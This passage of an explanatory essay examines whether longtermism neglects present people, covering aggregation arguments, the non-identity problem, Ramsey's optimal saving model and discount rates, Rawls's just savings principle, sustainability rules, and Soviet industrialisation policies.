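- People who reject aggregation altogether compare claims one at a time and help whoever has the strongest. A child without a net has more to gain than any future person, so they would buy nets, and they would still do so if there were 10⁴⁵ future people.
- People who accept partial aggregation add up harms only when they are similar enough in size. Ten people facing severe disability can outweigh one facing death, but no number of headaches can. They would probably buy nets as well, since one chance in 25 billion looks more like the headache than the disability.

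### Reasons not to add up small benefits

In an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, electrical equipment has fallen on Jones in the transmitter room of a television station and is giving him painful shocks. Rescuers can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match with an hour left. Many people think the rescuers should free Jones no matter how many viewers are watching. Philosophers who agree often add that nobody experiences the viewers' total annoyance, so no one has a worse complaint than Jones.

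Mogensen's *Staking Our Future* uses the case of Jones against the principle that high stakes settle what we ought to do. If watching football is good, then with enough viewers, leaving Jones where he is does more good than interrupting the match to free him, and adding viewers can make the difference as large as we like. Yet it still seems that the rescuers ought to free him. Mogensen was replying to a 2019 draft by Greaves and MacAskill, but the example also counts against the later wording, since no side constraint forbids interrupting the match and the rescuers' own projects are not involved.

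A longtermist could answer that freeing Jones is also the better outcome, because no amount of annoyance is as bad as an hour of shocks. Mogensen replies with a sequence like the one Beckstead and Thomas use for tiny chances. Each step relieves slightly milder pain in a much larger group, which seems better than the step before, until the pain is no worse than missing a match. By this reasoning, sparing enough viewers that annoyance is a better outcome than freeing Jones.

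But then the same steps might seem to show that the rescuers ought to leave Jones there. Mogensen replies that "ought", unlike "better than", doesn't carry over from step to step, and borrows an example from Johann Frick and Frances Kamm. A train is heading for five people. You ought to divert it onto a track where it will kill one woman instead. But you ought to let the five die rather than stop the train by pushing her in front of it, which would leave her with a life barely worth living. If "ought" carried over, you ought to divert the train and kill her rather than push her, even though pushing her would leave her better off and nobody worse off.

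Greaves and MacAskill reply that refusing to add up small benefits would also count against some obligations that people clearly have. Their examples are a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War, a citizen deciding whether to vote, and someone deciding whether to cut their carbon emissions. Each can expect to do only a tiny amount for any one other person. Yet in at least some of these cases, they argue, the person clearly ought to act, and the most natural explanation is that the total at stake is so large.

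Heikkinen is unconvinced, because someone who accepts partial aggregation can say that tiny benefits matter a great deal when nobody on the other side has a much stronger claim. On this view, people should vote, but not if they have to leave someone to die on the way to the polling station. People might also have a civic duty to vote, whatever good it does.

Greaves and MacAskill concede in a footnote that none of their examples involves giving up the chance to save many identified people, and that the examples may therefore differ in a relevant way from a choice between the near and the far future. This is a large concession because the cop-out objection is about people who go without help. It matters less for bed nets, since nobody knows which child a net will save, and more for famine relief or hospital care, where the people in need can be identified.

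### Small risks to very many people

Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, gives the most detailed account of why someone who doubts aggregation should help the living first. Curran assumes for the sake of argument that people who don't exist yet can have claims, but argues that these claims are very weak because there is so little anyone can reliably do for them.

In Curran's main example, a philanthropist called Arthur can either pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients, or fund AI security research that will halve a one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe that would kill all 100 million people in a country. The research saves 50 lives in expectation and the treatment saves ten. But the treatment would almost certainly save each patient, while the research would lower each citizen's risk of death by five in ten million.

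Someone who accepts partial aggregation could still count a tiny risk of death as similar enough to a large one. Curran tests this by imagining that Harry sees a child choking across a dangerous road. Harry would run a very small risk of being hit by a car if he crossed, but most people think he must cross anyway. Curran reasons that if Harry can't refuse to help in order to avoid a tiny risk to himself, he can't ask somebody else to let the child die to spare him that risk. Arthur's 100 million citizens are in the same position, so their claims shouldn't count against the patients.

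So far we have compared people's prospects before anyone knows what will happen. Some philosophers think we should instead look at the possible outcomes and ask how many people would die in each. This approach would seem to favor the research if each citizen faced a separate risk, since Arthur could then expect about 50 more people to die without it, and 50 deaths are worse than ten. But the catastrophe will kill everyone in the country or no one, so there is no possible outcome in which 50 people die. Arthur can't tell the ten patients that he let them die because 50 others would have died otherwise, since he is almost certain that no one else would have.

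A big bed net campaign is practically certain to save some children, because most children catch malaria independently of what happens to children in other countries. *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, whose title refers to the Against Malaria Foundation, applies Scanlon's contractualism to charity. Contractualism holds that an act is right if nobody could reasonably reject a principle that allows it. On this approach, donors should look for the most claims met per dollar, with each claim weighted by how much the person stands to gain.

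Mogensen rejects the principle that high stakes decide what people ought to do, but still offers a reason for caution. Suppose a government can either treat one dying patient or vaccinate the whole population. If a large benefit to one person always outweighs a tiny chance of benefit for each of many people, the government should treat the patient even if vaccination would save millions of lives. Mogensen writes that no one should take that seriously. Heikkinen agrees, and suggests that the strongest individual claim is only part of what makes an act right. If so, a big enough difference in expected lives can outweigh that claim. Heikkinen assumes that the longtermist option does more good, though not overwhelmingly more. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures it does at least 4,000 times as much, so the suggestion may not justify buying nets instead.

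Curran, in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, raises a more difficult case. A volcano above a city of ten million people has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing all of them. The government can pay either for engineering work that would remove the danger or for treatment that would save a dying man called Donald. The engineering saves 5,000 lives in expectation, but as in Arthur's case, either everyone dies or nobody does. The reasoning that favoured Arthur's patients also favours saving Donald. Curran calls this a hard bullet to bite.

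Curran replies that governments protect people from many natural disasters over many years. Any one project will probably turn out to have been unnecessary, but together they will almost certainly save people. Engineers also know how to protect a city from an eruption or an earthquake, so the only doubt is whether one will happen. With catastrophes in the far future, the main doubt is whether anything people do now will work.

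The reply justifies some disaster planning, though Curran points out weaknesses in it. A programme with a 70% chance of saving lives still seems worth having, but its beneficiaries would have weaker claims than Donald unless we allow some aggregation. The reply would also let a government justify a package that combines a good programme with a useless project.

The contrast with AI is weaker than it looks, because it depends on how great the danger is and how well people can reduce it. If this century's risk were 0.1%, Greaves and MacAskill's minimum, a programme that removed all of it would have only one chance in a thousand of making a difference. If the risk were 20%, and researchers knew how to remove it, humanity would be much like a city that expects an eruption. The objection is therefore much stronger against a donor chasing a remote possibility than against a government facing a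 serious danger it knows how to deal with.

Curran accepts that some readers will conclude that something is wrong with rejecting aggregation. Curran also suspects that no consistent theory can both require us to rescue one person, however many train passengers that delays, and allow us to work on catastrophic risks. Heikkinen thinks longtermists should argue against anti-aggregative views rather than try to accommodate them, because almost every project longtermists favour either gives small benefits to very many people or has a tiny chance of giving them large ones.

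### People who would not otherwise exist

Even someone willing to add up benefits faces a separate difficulty. Just as a trip to the shops can change which child a stranger conceives, a policy that affects the world for centuries will change who is born, until no one alive would have existed without it. If the policy makes life in 2500 much better, it still hasn't made anyone alive then better off, because without it other people would have lived instead. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

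Mogensen thinks the non-identity problem is the main obstacle to a duty to improve the far future. In his example, Hiroko has an infection that will make her child blind if she conceives now. If she waits a year, she will have a different child who can see. Mogensen assumes, as most people do, that blindness makes a life go somewhat worse. Most people also think Hiroko ought to wait. He agrees that waiting would be better, but doubts that she is obliged to.

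Mogensen asks us to consider different options for Hiroko. If she could have only the blind child or no child, she would be allowed to have the blind child. If she could have only the sighted child or no child, she would be allowed to have no child. It is hard to see why she would be forbidden to have the blind child when she could have the sighted one instead. Mogensen doesn't claim that this proves his point, because what is allowed in one comparison isn't always allowed in another. But he thinks that those who say Hiroko must wait need to explain why adding the option of a sighted child makes having the blind child wrong.

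One explanation is that telling her to have no child would ask too much, while telling her to wait a year would not. But even if she would be equally happy without children, it still seems that she may have the blind child rather than none. Another is that by waiting she could give a different child the same benefits without the harm. Yet a doctor who can save only one of two patients isn't obliged to choose the one who would recover without pain.

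Longtermists might say that we can't learn much about the whole future from a choice as small as Hiroko's. Mogensen replies that if she may choose the less happy child once, she may do it again whenever the choice comes up. With enough repetitions, the difference between always waiting and never waiting becomes as large as we like. It would then be permissible to make the future vastly worse than it could have been, even when the stakes are high.

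This last step is doubtful, because something that is allowed once isn't always allowed as a policy. People may turn down any one charity appeal, but most of us would think badly of someone with money to spare who turned down every appeal for fifty years.

Mogensen's conclusion is more believable when nobody involved is badly off. Few people think Hiroko must wait a year to have a child with extraordinary rather than ordinary eyesight. If future people are richer and healthier than we are, raising their average wellbeing will mostly mean that very well-off people exist instead of well-off ones, and that seems less urgent than helping a child with malaria.

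Mogensen argues, following Joshua Gert, that so much good can fail to create a duty because a reason can justify an act without requiring it. You may break a promise to meet a friend for lunch in order to save a stranger at great risk to your own life. You may also stay at home and play video games rather than take that risk. But you may not stay at home and play video games instead of keeping the promise. The reason to save the stranger is strong enough to justify breaking the promise, but it doesn't require you to take the risk.

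Mogensen suggests that the value of a happy new life can justify a couple having a child, even if it means extra burdens for them and others, but doesn't require them to, however happy the child would be. If the same is true of humanity as a whole, present people may work to bring about a long and happy future, but they have no duty to do so for the sake of those who would live in it. They would still have a duty not to create lives full of suffering, and duties to people now alive, who have an obvious interest in not dying in a catastrophe.

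### Climate change

Greaves and MacAskill object that if the non-identity problem cancelled our duties to future people, governments would have little duty to fight climate change. Almost all the expected damage will affect people not yet born, and any serious climate policy will change which people are born. But governments clearly ought to act. Mogensen could point to the harm that climate change will do to people now alive, and to the worst-off future people whose lives may not be worth living. This reply would still leave out most of the damage, since most people in a hotter world will probably have lives worth living.

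This is a good reply, and it is especially awkward for critics of longtermism who also want drastic cuts in emissions. They have to explain why people in 2150 have a claim on us, and it's hard to see why that explanation wouldn't also cover people in 3150. But longtermists need to show more than that, because people in 3150 could have a weaker claim on us than a child who is sick today.

Lloyd argues that mere closeness in time always strengthens certain duties, including the duty to save lives. Lloyd compares this to the special obligations that many philosophers already accept, and admits that almost all other moral philosophers dismiss the view out of hand. The view would explain why the living come first while leaving some duty to people in 2150. However, closeness in time would have to strengthen the duty a great deal. In the $4,000 example, if donors may add up expected lives, even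 a duty a hundred times stronger towards the living wouldn't outweigh the 4,000 at stake.

Floris (2026) asks the more basic question of whether people of the distant future have moral status now, and so can be owed anything. Longtermists often speak of a duty to do good that isn't owed to any particular person. If someone neglects such a duty, the world is worse than it could have been, but it is less clear that anyone has grounds to complain.

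### Who may use the future as a reason

The distinction between justifying and requiring also affects the charge that longtermists use the future as an excuse. Southan, in *Summary*, a short account of Mogensen's paper, says that reasons to improve the far future may be strong enough to justify neglecting duties to people now alive. If so, a donor who funds pandemic prevention instead of bed nets would have a real justification. Curran's argument, by contrast, implies that donors who could reliably save lives now would usually be wrong to choose such projects.

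Either way, the argument doesn't excuse people who talk about the far future but do nothing for it. As Southan puts it, someone who decides not to work for the future can't "just play video games instead". Similarly, saving a stranger justifies breaking a promise only if you try to save the stranger.

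## How much the present can be asked to give up

A donor choosing between bed nets and AI safety has usually already decided how much to give. A society also has to decide how much to give up, and the charge of endless deferral is about that decision. If people should always consume less today so that others can consume more later, it seems that nobody ever enjoys the result. Economists study this as a question about the saving rate, the share of output that a society invests instead of consuming.

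### Ramsey's question

In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey asked how much of its income a nation should save. He imagined a community that lasts forever with a constant population, and looked for the plan that gives its members the most enjoyment over all time. He gave later enjoyment full weight, writing that to discount it is "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination".

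Over an endless future, many different plans can produce infinite total enjoyment, so Ramsey couldn't simply pick the plan with the highest total. He assumed that wealth can raise enjoyment only up to a maximum level, which he called Bliss, and looked for the plan with the smallest total shortfall from it. His rule is that the amount saved each year, multiplied by the enjoyment from one more pound of spending, should equal the gap between Bliss and present enjoyment.

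Keynes showed Ramsey a simple way to see why. Take a family with £500 a year that saves £300 and spends £200. In Ramsey's illustrative figures, spending £200 gives the family 3 units of enjoyment a year, 5 short of the 8 it would have at Bliss. Saving £299 instead would delay every later stage, including Bliss, by 1/300 of a year, and the family would lose 5 × 1/300, or 1/60 of a unit. At this level of spending, one more pound adds about 1/60 of a unit. The gain and the loss are equal, so £300 is the right amount to save.

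That is 60% of the family's income, which Ramsey admitted was "greatly in excess of that which anyone would normally suggest". He noted that he had left out new inventions, which might make people richer without saving, and wars and earthquakes, which might destroy what they had saved. He also assumed that every later generation would keep saving for the same reasons and not selfishly spend what it inherited.

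### The best saving rate in the simplest growth model

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019), the economist Partha Dasgupta works out the answer for a very simple economy. A country has a stock of capital, meaning everything that helps it produce, including machines, knowledge and forests. Each unit of capital yields r units of output a year and never wears out. The country can either consume the output or add it to the stock, and adding to the stock is its only way to grow.

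How a planner values consumption depends on δ, the yearly rate of pure time preference, and η, which measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. The value of one more unit to someone who consumes C is proportional to 1/C^η. If η is 1, a unit is worth a quarter as much to someone who consumes four times as much, and if η is 2, one sixteenth as much.

Suppose the planner invests a unit this year instead of letting people consume it. Next year they can have 1 + r units. But each of those units is worth less, by δ because it comes later and by η × g because people are richer, where g is the growth rate of consumption. On the best plan there is nothing to gain by moving a unit in either direction, so the return exactly makes up for the loss of value:

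r = δ + ηg, and therefore g = (r − δ)/η

Economists call this the Ramsey rule. Capital then has to grow at the same rate as consumption. If it grew more slowly, the country would eventually run out of it, and if it grew faster, the country would pile up capital that nobody ever used. A country that invests a share s of its output makes its capital grow by s × r a year. So s × r = g, and the best saving rate is:

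s = (r − δ)/(ηr)

The table gives the results when the return on capital is 5% a year. Dasgupta takes the last three pairs of values from studies of climate change by the economists William Cline, William Nordhaus and Nicholas Stern.

| Values of η and δ | Best saving rate | Yearly growth of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| η = 2, δ = 2% | 30% | 1.5% |
| η = 2, δ = 0 | 50% | 2.5% |
| η = 1, δ = 0 | 100% | nobody ever consumes |
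| Cline: η = 1.5, δ = 0 | 67% | 3.3% |
| Nordhaus: η = 1, δ = 3% | 40% | 2.0% |
| Stern: η = 1, δ = 0.1% | 98% | 4.9% |

If a country saves half its output forever, its people start with half of what they could have consumed, but their consumption then grows by 2.5% a year. After 28 years they consume more than they would have if they had saved nothing, so many of those who made this heavy sacrifice live to benefit from it.

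The result is very different when η is 1 and there is no pure time preference. Raising the saving rate from 98% to 99% halves what people consume today. Consumption catches up after about 1,400 years, and every later generation gains. Total welfare catches up after about 2,800 years, so over an endless future the higher rate is better. The same reasoning favours 99.9% over 99%, but at 100% everybody starves, which is the worst plan of all. There is always a reason to defer more consumption, as critics complain, and without pure time preference this problem disappears only if η is greater than 1.

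Assuming a finite future does little to reduce the sacrifice required of people today. If humanity were certain to last a million years and then end, the best plan with η at 1 would let people today consume one part in 50,000 of their output.

The formula also leaves out how rich a country is. Dasgupta calls the 98% figure outlandish, especially because it holds however little capital the country starts with. People need a minimum level of consumption to stay alive, which matters a great deal in poor countries, such as those where communist governments pushed up investment.

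Mogensen, in *Moral demands and the far future*, reports a dispute about how much we can learn from this crude model. Brad DeLong and Stern object that the best savings rate falls substantially if productivity also grows by itself. Dasgupta answers that capital in the model already includes knowledge and skill. Mogensen points out that a rate close to 100% could fall a long way and still be too high. When the economist James Mirrlees made Ramsey's model more realistic in 1967, his estimates still implied that present generations should save up to 50% of their net income. China has saved 40–45% in recent years, which is exceptionally high.

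### Counting later welfare for less

Many economists respond by adding some pure time preference. Arrow (1995), in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, notes that estimates of η are 1.5 or less, so treating all generations alike would require saving at least two thirds of output. He calls this an "incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation" and concludes that pure time preference must be positive, perhaps 1% a year.

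He also gives a simple version of an argument by the economist Tjalling Koopmans. Suppose only the first generation can give up some of its income, and doing so gives every later generation a tiny benefit, forever. If all generations count equally, the sum of these benefits is infinite, so however much the first generation gives up, it should give up more. Koopmans, and later Peter Diamond, proved more generally that a ranking of endless sequences of generations can't give every generation equal weight if it meets two conditions. Helping one generation and harming none must always count as an improvement, and very similar sequences must always get similar scores.

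These are serious difficulties for anyone who adds up welfare without limit. They show that something in the calculation has to change, but it isn't obvious that it should be the weight given to later people. Arrow's 1% discount rate on welfare reduces the present generation's sacrifice surprisingly little. With η at 1.5 and a return of 5%, it lowers the best saving rate only from 67% to 53% of output. Lowering that to about a quarter takes a discount rate of 3%.

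Mogensen calculates that if we discount future welfare by even 1% a year, sparing one person alive today a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth about as much as preventing 4 × 10¹⁵ deaths 5,000 years from now. At 3%, one death today outweighs 2.6 million deaths 500 years from now. A discount rate high enough to make the saving rate look reasonable therefore gives distant people almost no weight in decisions unrelated to saving, such as where to bury nuclear waste.

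The political philosopher John Rawls adds that pure time preference is arbitrary. People in 2026 could discount people in 2126 because they are far away, but people in 2126 could discount us for the same reason. The living have an advantage only because they make the decision, and Rawls thinks it unjust for them to use it to favor themselves. He suspects that economists who need the discount to avoid requiring extreme saving started from a mistaken principle.

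Discounting for the chance of extinction is different. Even a planner who cares equally about everyone will give later benefits less weight if humanity might die out before they arrive. The risk enters the formula in the same place as δ. With a return of 4% and η at 1, Mogensen finds that a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction still gives a saving rate of about 97.5%. In this model, lowering the risk raises the amount that people should save.

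Economists are divided over pure time preference. Mogensen cites a survey of two hundred specialists in discounting, 38% of whom favoured a rate of 0.1% or less. Ramsey told a Cambridge discussion group that the eventual death of the universe hardly mattered to him, because "its present value at compound interest is almost nothing". Dasgupta (2023), in *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*, reports the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's view that Ramsey was describing his own feelings in the talk, while in the 1928 paper he was asking what a society should do.

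### Favouring one's own generation

Arrow was not happy to say that later people matter less, and he ended his lecture with a different justification. He accepted that morality requires treating all generations alike, but he didn't think we must always do everything that impartial morality recommends. In his view, each generation may give its own welfare extra weight while weighting all later generations equally. This prerogative is like a parent's permission to pay for piano lessons, except that it belongs to a whole generation.

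The next generation has the same permission, so it will spend part of what it inherits. People who foresee this will consider it when deciding how much to leave. Arrow uses earlier work by Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak to argue that the result looks much as if everyone discounted the future at a constant rate, although nobody thinks that people in 2300 matter less than people in 2200.

Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, defends discounting on similar grounds. He suggests that philosophers agree on zero pure time preference partly because they overlook reasons that depend on who is deciding. He thinks people now alive may have a stronger duty to their nearer descendants than to remote ones. Parfit had objected that such special ties are no reason to discount grave harms. A parent may spend more on their own child than on a stranger's, for example, but that doesn't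 make it any better to poison the stranger's child.

Arrow's permission for a generation to favour itself is a good reason not to save 67% of output. But it is a poor excuse for a rich person to do nothing for anyone, because their generation includes children with malaria, and putting that generation first is a reason to help those children.

### Just savings

Rawls proposes a limit on saving that doesn't weigh one generation's total welfare against another's. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he imagines people choosing principles for their society without knowing who they are or which generation they belong to. They compare how much they would be willing to set aside for their children at each level of wealth with what they would feel entitled to claim from their parents. Rawls expects them to settle on a low rate for poor societies and a higher one for richer societies, where saving is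 less of a burden.

For Rawls, the purpose of saving is to establish just institutions and the material base they need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* describes two stages in his theory. Until just institutions are secure, people must save for their successors. Afterwards they need only preserve those institutions and pass on at least the equivalent of what they received. Rawls doesn't think just institutions require great wealth, and he suspects that beyond some point more wealth hinders them.

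Rawls had to explain why anyone would agree to save for later generations, since people who choose a principle today can't make their ancestors save for them. He first assumed that people care about their descendants. In later work he dropped this assumption and said that people should choose the principle they would want all earlier generations to have followed.

Rawls also discusses the old complaint that progress is unfair to earlier generations. The Russian writer Alexander Herzen saw "chronological unfairness" in human progress, because later people profit from the work of earlier people without making the same sacrifices. Kant was troubled that earlier generations should carry burdens for the sake of later ones, and that only the last would enjoy the finished result. Rawls considers these feelings natural but misplaced, because time runs in one direction, so later people can't repay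 earlier ones, and a fact that nobody can change is neither just nor unjust.

This is a fair answer when each generation gives up a modest amount. It would be a very poor answer to someone who had to give up nearly everything, but Rawls doesn't offer it for that case. His principle limits what anyone can demand, and he thinks no generation exists merely to serve later ones.

Rawls's remarks on Keynes show how strictly he limits what the present can be asked to give up. Keynes argued that inequality before the First World War allowed European countries to build up capital quickly, because the rich invested their money instead of spending it. Rawls replies that the gains to later generations can't justify the hardship of workers at the time. A defender of that inequality would have to show that these workers would have been even worse off under any other arrangement. Communist governments that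 held down consumption to pay for steelworks would have to pass the same test.

### Richer descendants and no descendants

A planner can also lower the saving rate by raising η. If extra consumption loses value quickly, there is less reason to go without now so that richer people can have more later. Dasgupta has suggested values between 2 and 4, which in the simple model with no pure time preference give saving rates between 50% and 25%. If consumption grows by 2% a year, it rises about sevenfold in a century, and with η at 2, an extra unit would then be worth about one fiftieth as much as it is now.

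This reply commits people who are rich today to large sacrifices. Mogensen considers someone who consumes $36,000 a year and could prevent a 1% fall in the consumption of someone living on $360. If η = 2, the richer person should be willing to give up as much as half their consumption, $18,000, to save the poorer one $3.60. So if you refuse to save for your descendants because they will be richer than you, you should accept very large duties to people who are poorer than you now.

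Future people will be richer only on average. Some of the people whom climate change harms in 2100 will probably be poorer than many of those who would pay to prevent it. Mogensen cites an argument by Marc Fleurbaey and Stéphane Zuber that when even the poorest people who pay for a policy are richer than its poorest beneficiaries, we should give more weight to its future benefits than to present ones.

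The diminishing value of extra consumption gives no reason to neglect extinction risk, because preventing extinction allows people to exist rather than making well-off people richer. Suppose η is 2 and a life on $1,000 a year is only just worth living. On a scale where 0 is a year of such a life and 1 is the most that any amount of money can provide, a year on $10,000 is worth 0.9 and a year on $40,000 is worth 0.975. Raising someone from $10,000 to $40,000 therefore adds 0.075 a year. Bringing about a life on $10,000 that would otherwise never have existed adds 0.9 a year, which is twelve times as much. The richer our descendants would be, the more value is lost if they never live.

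This reasoning assumes the disputed claim that it is good for happy people to come into existence. According to the encyclopedia's entry on intergenerational justice, the view that we owe future people a decent life if they exist, but don't owe anyone existence, may give no reason to prefer a future full of excellent lives to a future without people. But there are other reasons to care whether humanity survives. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler thinks that many things people do now, such as medical research, would lose much of their point if nobody came after them. Others argue that we owe it to our predecessors and contemporaries not to destroy what they worked to hand on.

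### Whether a rule of sustainability can set the limit

Sustainability, which governments and companies often promise, is one possible answer to how much each generation should leave. On an influential reading, it requires the present generation to choose so that welfare can at least stay level from each generation to the next. Bykvist (2026), in *What the Demands of Sustainability Can(not) Be*, explains why the philosophers Susumu Cato and Katie Steele think this requirement is harder to turn into a rule than it looks.

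Each possible future can be written as a sequence of welfare levels, starting with the people alive now. In (1, 2, 3), the present generation has 1, its children 2 and its grandchildren 3. A sequence is sustained if welfare never falls from one generation to the next. A rule that permits only sustained sequences fails because there may be none to choose. Adding "if there is one" solves that problem, but the rule would still let people choose (1, 2, 3) when (2, 3, 4) was available and better for everybody.

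Cato and Steele therefore consider a stricter rule called Hard-Constraint Sustainability. A sequence is efficient if no available alternative is better for some generation and worse for none. The rule is that if any available sequence is both sustained and efficient, people may choose only sequences of that kind. They prove that this rule conflicts with other requirements that sound harmless, including that something must always be permissible and that a permissible option stays permissible when other options disappear.

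Four sequences are enough to see how the trouble arises, if we also assume that people should never choose an inefficient sequence:

- A is (2, 2, 6)
- B is (3, 2, 6)
- C is (3, 3, 3)
- D is (4, 3, 3)

A and C are sustained, while B and D are not. If only A and B are available, A is ruled out because B is better for the present generation and worse for nobody. If only C and D are available, C is ruled out for the same reason. If only B and C are available, the sustainability rule forbids B because C is sustained and efficient. If only A and D are available, it forbids D because A is sustained and efficient. If all four are available, a permissible option would also have to be permissible in each of these pairs that includes it. Each option is ruled out in one of the pairs, so none of the four is permissible.

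B is A with one more unit for people alive now, and D is C with one more unit for them. Nobody loses from the extra unit, but it makes the sequence decline, so the rule counts against it. Sustainability also sets no limit on sacrifice, because a sequence in which the living have almost nothing and everyone later has plenty, such as (0, 8, 9), is sustained. It may determine how much we must leave to others, but anyone who wants to protect the living from excessive demands needs another principle.

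### Limits on what morality can demand

Parfit thought the sensible response to Ramsey's result was to deny that we must always do the most good, and to limit how much anyone has to sacrifice. Mogensen agrees that we need some limit, but argues that the limits philosophers designed with global poverty in mind work badly when the beneficiaries are in the far future.

Prerogatives are one such limit. On a simple version of Samuel Scheffler's proposal, you may count your own welfare k times as much as a stranger's. Mogensen assumes that 10¹⁶ people could live in the future, so cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred million lives. For you to be allowed to refuse to die for a slightly larger cut, k has to be more than a hundred million. But then you could also refuse to take a one-in-a-million risk of death even when taking it would certainly save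 almost a hundred strangers, which seems far too selfish.

The result depends on adding up tiny chances for enormous numbers of people, so those who reject that kind of aggregation need not accept the result. For those who accept the aggregation, no single value of k gives believable answers about both strangers in danger today and the far future.

Liam Murphy and others suggest that you need only do your fair share, meaning what you would have to do if everyone else did theirs. This greatly reduces what you have to do about poverty, because each share would be small if all rich people helped. But it increases how much you have to save, because the money we invest does the most good if every later generation keeps investing it, so the best saving rate is higher when everyone cooperates. It also increases what you have to do about extinction risk, because getting humanity through this century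 does less good if our descendants will be reckless in the next.

The usual reasons for the fair-share limit don't excuse us from making up for what earlier generations failed to do, because those reasons apply only to people who could still act. Murphy's reason is that other people's duties remain theirs even when they ignore them, but the dead can no longer carry out theirs. L. Jonathan Cohen's reason is that people will do less if they expect others to make up for it, but nobody can give the dead an incentive.

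Utilitarianism can require large sacrifices even in a world without extreme poverty. In the growth model, everyone in a generation is equally rich and there is no emergency, yet the best saving rate can be close to 100% because investment is productive, which is normally a good thing. This counts against a defense sometimes made of utilitarianism, that it would require little of us if there were no extreme poverty.

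Mogensen's argument about people who are poor now bears most directly on the cop-out objection. Defenders of utilitarianism used to answer the complaint that it demands too much by pointing out that other theories are much harder on the poor, because they let rich people keep money that would save lives. Mogensen thinks longtermists can no longer give this reply. If utilitarians should spend their money on the far future, their theory is also hard on the poor, since it directs help away from them. Tyler Cowen has suggested that utilitarianism could favour moving money from the poor to the rich, who earn higher returns on it, although Mogensen notes that many people would dispute this. Mogensen finds utilitarianism less plausible because of its treatment of the poor, but accepts that others will judge differently.

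These arguments are about what a theory could require in principle. In practice, longtermists can reply that rich societies are far from any plausible limit on sacrifice. Greaves and MacAskill estimate costs for asteroid, pandemic and AI projects that total about $252 billion. The world produces more than $100 trillion a year, so the projects would cost about a quarter of 1% of one year's output. If they cost ten times as much and governments spread the spending over a decade, it would still be about a quarter of 1% of output each year, compared with the saving rate of two thirds that Arrow objected to.

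This reply is convincing for extinction risk, at least until the cheap and useful projects run out. It doesn't work for plans to make our descendants as rich as possible, since those can absorb half of everything people produce. The reply also means that if a rich country can afford to prevent pandemics without coming close to the limit of what anyone could ask of it, it can afford bed nets too, and can't justify cutting one to pay for the other by saying it has already given all it should.

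## What communist governments asked people to give up for the future

Critics who call longtermism a cop-out often point to the Soviet Union and China, whose governments held down what people could eat and buy to build industry. These governments demanded far more than the quarter of 1% of output that would cover the projects in Greaves and MacAskill's estimates. They often told people that they would live to enjoy the results, or that foreign enemies would destroy the country if they slowed down, rather than appealing to later generations.

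### Preobrazhensky and the price of grain

In the mid-1920s the Soviet state owned the large factories, but most people were peasants who worked their own plots. Under the New Economic Policy, which Lenin had introduced in 1921, they could sell their grain on a market. The state wanted many more factories and couldn't borrow much abroad, so its economists argued about who should pay for them. In the best-known answer, *The New Economics* (1926), Evgeny Preobrazhensky said the peasants should. He called this primitive socialist accumulation, adapting Marx's phrase for the way early capitalists had acquired their first capital.

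The main tool was prices. Suppose a family's grain is worth 100 roubles on an open market and the state pays 80. If the family spends the 80 on cloth that cost the state 60 to make, the state has got the grain for 60 roubles and can put the other 40 into factories. Economists call this gap between low farm prices and high factory prices the price scissors. Preobrazhensky liked it because it was much easier to collect than a tax. Workers would pay more for factory goods too, but he thought the state could raise their wages by the same amount, so that only the peasants would end up poorer.

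In 1984 the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz tested both claims in a model of a country that can't easily export more. In the model, low farm prices left more to invest, but workers lost as well. When grain prices are low, peasants sell less, so the towns have less food and the state has to keep wages low enough that workers buy only what is available. John Knight later showed that workers can avoid this loss if the state can force peasants to hand over their grain.

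Preobrazhensky defended the plan as necessary for the state's survival, not as a gift to remote descendants. In a passage that appears in English as *On the Economics of Industrialization* (1926), he calls getting through this period quickly "a question of life or death for the socialist state". He argued that a state relying only on what its own factories earned would risk collapse or have to go on accumulating indefinitely. So he wanted a heavy burden partly to keep it short. He also set a limit on the speed, but only for the sake of workers. Since they now ran the state, he argued, they couldn't treat their own health and labour as capitalists had, and they would hold down their wages out of "conscious self-restraint". The peasants' protection was his opposition to taking grain by force, which let a family keep its harvest if it thought the price too low.

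Nikolai Bukharin and other leading Bolsheviks attacked the theory. According to the encyclopedia entry *Primitive Socialist Accumulation*, they probably did so because Preobrazhensky had used the word "exploitation" for a socialist policy. Writers still disagree about how far Stalin later carried out the plan. Stalin suppressed the book as "Trotskyist", and Preobrazhensky was shot in the purge of 1937.

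### Collectivisation and the famine

In 1928 Stalin abandoned the New Economic Policy and began the first five-year plan, which put heavy industry first. *Was Stalin Necessary for Russia's Economic Development?* (Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues, 2013) traces the theory behind his policies to a growth model by the Soviet economist Grigory Feldman. In models of this kind, a country that wants more consumer goods later should first build the factories that make machines.

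A simple example shows why the idea appealed to planners. Suppose a country has 100 machines that can build other machines, and each builds one every five years. If planners put all 20 new machines a year into clothing factories, the country has 200 more clothing machines after ten years. If they use every new machine to build further machines, the country has no extra clothing machines after ten years, but it has about 620 machine-builders, which can build 124 machines a year. If planners then switch to clothing, the number of clothing machines overtakes the first plan's in the twelfth year, and the lead keeps growing. Delaying the switch by another year always means more clothing eventually, so by this arithmetic planners should always wait a little longer.

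All this assumes that people survive the ten years and that the machines keep working as well as before. In the Soviet Union neither assumption held. The state needed grain to export in return for foreign machinery, and peasants could refuse to sell at a low price. So officials merged their plots into collective farms, where the state could take the grain directly. Making peasants poorer was also meant to push them into the towns to work, according to Cheremukhin and colleagues' summary of their work for the website VoxEU. The government crushed 1,300 peasant riots in 1929 and more than 6,500 in March 1930 alone, when 1.4 million people took part.

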